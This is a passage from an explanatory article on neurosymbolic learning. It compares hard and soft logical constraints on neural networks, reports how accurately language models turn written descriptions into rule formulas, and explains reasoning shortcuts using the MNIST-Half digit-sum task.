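In the first table above, an ordinary network satisfied the road requirements 65% of the time, far more often than the 2022 models. The tasks differ, since Bortolotti and colleagues gave their network a short clip cropped around one object, while the earlier models also had to find the objects. With the correct formula, the guaranteed layer raised the F1 score from 0.27 to 0.31.

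### When a language model writes the rules

A guaranteed layer enforces the formula it receives, including any mistakes in it. To test how much such mistakes matter, Bortolotti and colleagues had language models translate written descriptions into formulas. Each model received the names and meanings of all the labels, so it did not have to decide which concepts the rules should use. It could also use error messages to correct syntax errors.

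One study judged each formula by comparing the set of outcomes it allows with the set that the correct formula allows. A formula is too strict if it excludes valid outcomes and too loose if it admits invalid ones, and it can be both. With detailed descriptions, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had an average F1 score of 0.79 on this comparison across all prompt and output formats, and 0.98 with its best format, while gemma3-27b averaged 0.04. Models did better when they wrote Python code for a constraint library than when they wrote the formula directly. F1 scores tended to be about 0.14 lower for formulas with ten times as many clauses.

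They then trained networks with formulas from three models. gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, olmo3-32b-think for 12 and qwen3-8b for 11. Of these 41 formulas, 37 allowed exactly the right outcomes. The table shows the other four. The changes for the guaranteed layer are relative to the same layer with the correct formula, and those for semantic loss are relative to a network without rules.

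| Task and model | Type of error | Outcomes allowed, relative to the correct formula | Layer, F1 | Semantic loss, F1 | Semantic loss, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes 2, qwen3-8b | too strict | 2% | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Warcraft, gpt-oss-120b | too loose | 175% | −0.03 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Warcraft, olmo3-32b-think | too loose | 175% | −0.01 | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| Road scenes, gpt-oss-120b | both | 103% | −0.09 | +0.02 | +0.16 |

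The overly strict formula excluded most of the labels in the training data. With semantic loss, the penalty therefore conflicted with the labels, and the share of predictions that satisfied the correct formula fell from 0.66 to 0.43. With the guaranteed layer, consistency stayed at 1.00 because every outcome the strict formula allows is also valid under the correct one, but the layer could not produce most of the right answers. Because consistency can be perfect even when a rule is too strict, only a comparison with labelled examples can detect the error.

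A formula that is too loose does less harm because the network can learn from the training labels what the formula leaves out. This helps only when new inputs resemble the training data. The two Warcraft formulas are weak evidence that loose formulas do less harm. Both allow 1.75 times as many outcomes as the correct formula, but their effects on F1 under semantic loss differ by 0.23, so training on that task evidently varies a great deal from run to run.

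Some of the changes for the guaranteed layer are probably also unrelated to errors in the formula. Two formulas can allow the same outcomes but compile into different circuits, which require different training settings. On the second shapes task, the layer lost 0.04 to 0.05 even with correct formulas, so the strict formula accounts for only about half of the 0.11 loss. On the first shapes task, a correct machine-written formula lowered F1 by 0.09, as much as the flawed formula did for road scenes.

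When Bortolotti and colleagues left some detail out of the descriptions, only 22 of the 40 usable formulas were exactly right, and the average loss of F1 with the guaranteed layer rose from less than 0.03 to between 0.12 and 0.15. On a task with photographs in ten classes, two loose formulas allowed about 19 times as many outcomes as the correct one and lowered F1 by 0.06 and 0.07. Correct machine-written formulas lowered F1 by the same amount on that task, so the looseness itself seems to have done no harm. A formula that was too loose in some places and too strict in others lowered F1 by 0.55. On the second shapes task, two formulas that allowed only 2% of the valid outcomes lowered F1 by 0.26 and 0.36.

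Given a vague description, qwen3-8b wrote the worst formula for road scenes. Every prediction from the layer satisfied that formula but broke the correct requirements, and F1 fell from 0.31 to 0.03. gpt-oss-120b's formula for the same description allowed 77 times as many outcomes as it should have, and 12% of the layer's predictions broke the correct requirements.

Even a logically correct formula could produce bad results. On Sudoku, all three models' formulas for the vague description were equivalent to the original, yet F1 fell by 0.23 to 0.49. A designer therefore has to test the trained network as well as check the formula's logic.

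### Correct rules that improve accuracy only slightly

Buleshnyi and colleagues generate artificial tasks whose outputs always obey a known formula, so researchers can compare enforcement methods on rules that contain no errors. The generator creates a random formula made of clauses, then trains a small network to map inputs to outputs. If an output breaks the formula, a solver replaces it with the valid output that changes the fewest labels.

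The ratio of clauses to labels controls how restrictive the formula is. Tasks were hardest for an ordinary network when this ratio was about 2. A formula with fewer clauses excludes little, so it hardly complicates the pattern to be learned, while one with many more leaves so few valid outputs that choosing among them is easy. Tasks were also harder when different formulas applied to different regions of the inputs.

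The table shows the change in accuracy from an ordinary network, in percentage points. A prediction counts as accurate only if every label is right. "Solver" means replacing an invalid prediction with the nearest valid one, and "sequential" means the paper's network that predicts the labels in sequence without the formula.

| Clauses per label | CCN+ | Solver | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 |
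| 3 | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 |
| 4 | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 |

CCN+ made little difference. Its gains and losses in this table are at most about 1.3 times their standard errors, so they could be due to chance. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest that adjusting one label at a time finds worse corrections than searching for the nearest valid output. Their result is compatible with the gains CCN+'s developers report, because random clauses differ from the simple exclusions and hierarchies in most real datasets.

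The nearest valid output can still be wrong. In one small example, the formula rules out two of the eight combinations of three labels. The invalid output 100 is one change away from 000, 110 and 101, which are all valid, and the formula provides no basis for choosing among them. The solver does better when the network's other labels are right and only one value can repair the output.

Rules helped less as the training data grew. At a ratio of 2, the solver improved accuracy by 5.3 points with 80 training examples, 2.9 with 4,000 and 1.7 with 16,000. CCN+ went from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 1.3. The sequential network was more accurate throughout, but it doesn't guarantee that its output satisfies the constraints. Buleshnyi and colleagues propose passing that output to the solver to guarantee this.

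The methods differed more when the outputs were real numbers. A layer that adjusts one number at a time increased the average error by 38% at a ratio of 2, while the solver reduced it by 3%. Preparing the layer took too long at higher ratios. The study did not test semantic loss or the semantic probabilistic layer, so its results can't show whether soft or hard rules work better on these tasks.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

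A network can satisfy correct rules and still misread its input. This failure, called a reasoning shortcut, can occur when training provides only the result of a rule and the network has to discover the concepts in it. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, study it with a task called MNIST-Half. Each example contains two images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and the sum of the digits, but not the digits themselves. Only four pairs occur:

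0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6

The first sum forces the network to read images of 0 as 0, and the second then forces it to read images of 1 as 1. The other two only require that if the network reads images of 2 as some number a, it reads images of 3 as 5 − a and images of 4 as 6 − a. Answers are limited to 0 to 4, so three readings are possible.

| Images of 2 | Images of 3 | Images of 4 | Third sum | Fourth sum | 3 + 4 |
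|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

All three readings give the right sums in training, so neither the training loss nor a count of violations distinguishes them. The last column shows how the two wrong readings fail on a new pair. A layer that guarantees the rules are satisfied would not help, because the wrong readings break no rule.

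Shortcuts arise when the concepts have no labels of their own, more than one reading of them fits the training data and rules, and the network is flexible enough to learn a wrong one. The more information the result discards, the more readings fit. For example, if the result shows only whether the sum is odd or even, the network can read every odd digit as an even one and every even digit as an odd one and still get the right result. Takemura and Inoue tested methods on sums where only the remainder after division by a number k is given. All the methods had trouble recognizing digits when k was between 2 and 5, and several did better at somewhat higher values.

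The same can happen with safety rules. Suppose a robot has the rule that holding a sharp object near a person is unsafe, and its training images are labeled only "safe" or "unsafe". If every sharp object in those images is metal and no blunt one is, a network can learn "metal" in place of "sharp" and still classify every image correctly. It would then classify holding a shard of glass near a person as safe.

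### Removing shortcuts

Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 can remove the ambiguity. The network already has to read 0 correctly, so this sum forces it to read images of 2 as 2, which also determines 3 and 4. Labeling one image of a 2 would have the same effect if the network reads all images of 2 alike. A few concept labels can therefore help as much as a rule, if they cover the concepts that the rules don't determine. Takemura and Inoue did not test such labels, so this argument is based only on arithmetic.

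The experiments included added sums. The proposed method gives each statement about the digits its own atom, adds an atom z that becomes true when a rule is broken, and trains the network to keep z false. NeurASP, an earlier system, uses a logic solver during training. The table shows the percentage of digits from 0 to 4 that each method recognized.

| Sums added to the first four | Possible readings | Takemura and Inoue's method | NeurASP | Semantic loss |
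|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 19.1 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 19.1 |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 3 | 1 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 19.4 |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 4 | 1 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 23.2 |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 3, 0 + 4 | 1 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 27.1 |

A score of 41.1% matches what a shortcut would produce, because images of 0 and 1 make up about 41% of the standard test images for these digits. Training can also miss the correct reading when the rules allow no other. Adding one sum leaves only the correct reading, yet the new method recognized just 68.3% of the digits with it and needed all three to reach 99.5%.

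Semantic loss seems to have had a different problem in this test, which is that it failed to learn the sums at all. Any reading that satisfies the first two sums gets at least the images of 0 and 1 right, so its score of 19% cannot come from a reading that satisfies all the rules. The score matches what a network would get by calling every image a 0. The result is therefore little evidence of how prone semantic loss is to shortcuts.

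The rules in the paper's worked example also specify the digits. For instance, a sum of 5 requires a 2 in the first image and a 3 in the second. Taken literally, these rules amount to labelling both digits and would leave no ambiguity even with four sums, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from arithmetic and how much from the way the rules were written.

A second experiment tested whether a network would satisfy a rule by predicting that its premise is false. Takemura and Inoue removed all the labels for images of 6 and supplied the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The table gives the results as percentages. A high number in the last column and a low one in the middle column mean that the network satisfied the rule this way without learning the conclusion.

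| Method | All digits recognized | Sixes recognized | Rotated sixes not called 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4 | 0.0 | 33.0 |
| Semantic loss | 76.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| NeurASP | 87.6 | 0.0 | 98.8 |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 96.7 | 92.3 | 77.7 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 97.7 | 35.0 |

The new method learned to recognize most sixes, but DeepStochLog, an earlier system based on probabilistic grammars, did slightly better. When nines were hidden instead of sixes, the new method recognized 65.6% of the nines and DeepStochLog recognized 96.2%. On a second dataset of handwritten digits, the new method recognized only 42.4% of the sixes.

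Takemura and Inoue attribute their success to the direct link between each network output and one atom, which they argue forces definite answers. But when z is false, their encoding penalizes a violation by its Łukasiewicz score, which a network can bring to zero by lowering the value of the premise. The encoding therefore does not rule out the shortcut. NeurASP also links outputs to atoms, and it failed the test with sixes. All of these experiments used images of digits, so it is not known whether the method would help with harder concepts.

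### When a soft rule is safer

A hard rule is most justified when an invalid output would be useless or dangerous whatever the evidence, such as a route with a gap or a traffic light that is both red and green. On the Warcraft maps, Ahmed and colleagues found that even when the layer that guarantees valid routes did not choose the correct one, the cost of its route was very close to the lowest possible. A soft rule would sometimes have allowed a route that did not reach its destination.

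A soft rule is safer than a hard one when the rule has exceptions or may be wrong. A hard rule gets every exception wrong, but a sufficiently confident network can override a soft rule and give the correct answer. Because the network can override it, a soft rule can't guarantee that the output will satisfy it.

A designer can make loose rules hard and narrower rules soft. The results with machine-written formulas suggest that a hard rule should be too loose rather than too strict when its exact limits are uncertain, because training can supply what the rule leaves out but cannot restore an answer that it forbids. Giunchiglia and colleagues checked each ROAD-R requirement against all the labelled examples. This simple test can find rules that are too strict, but it cannot detect exceptions that are missing from the data.

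A hard rule also hides how much the network's output conflicts with it. In the running example, the network gives the valid outcomes a total probability of 0.37, which a hard rule scales up to 1. For the report where the network gives a violation a probability of 0.999, the rule scales 0.001 up to 1, so both final predictions look equally valid. If the network was trained without the layer, a program can record the total probability of the valid outcomes before scaling and send reports with very low values to a person, who can check whether the network or the rule is wrong.
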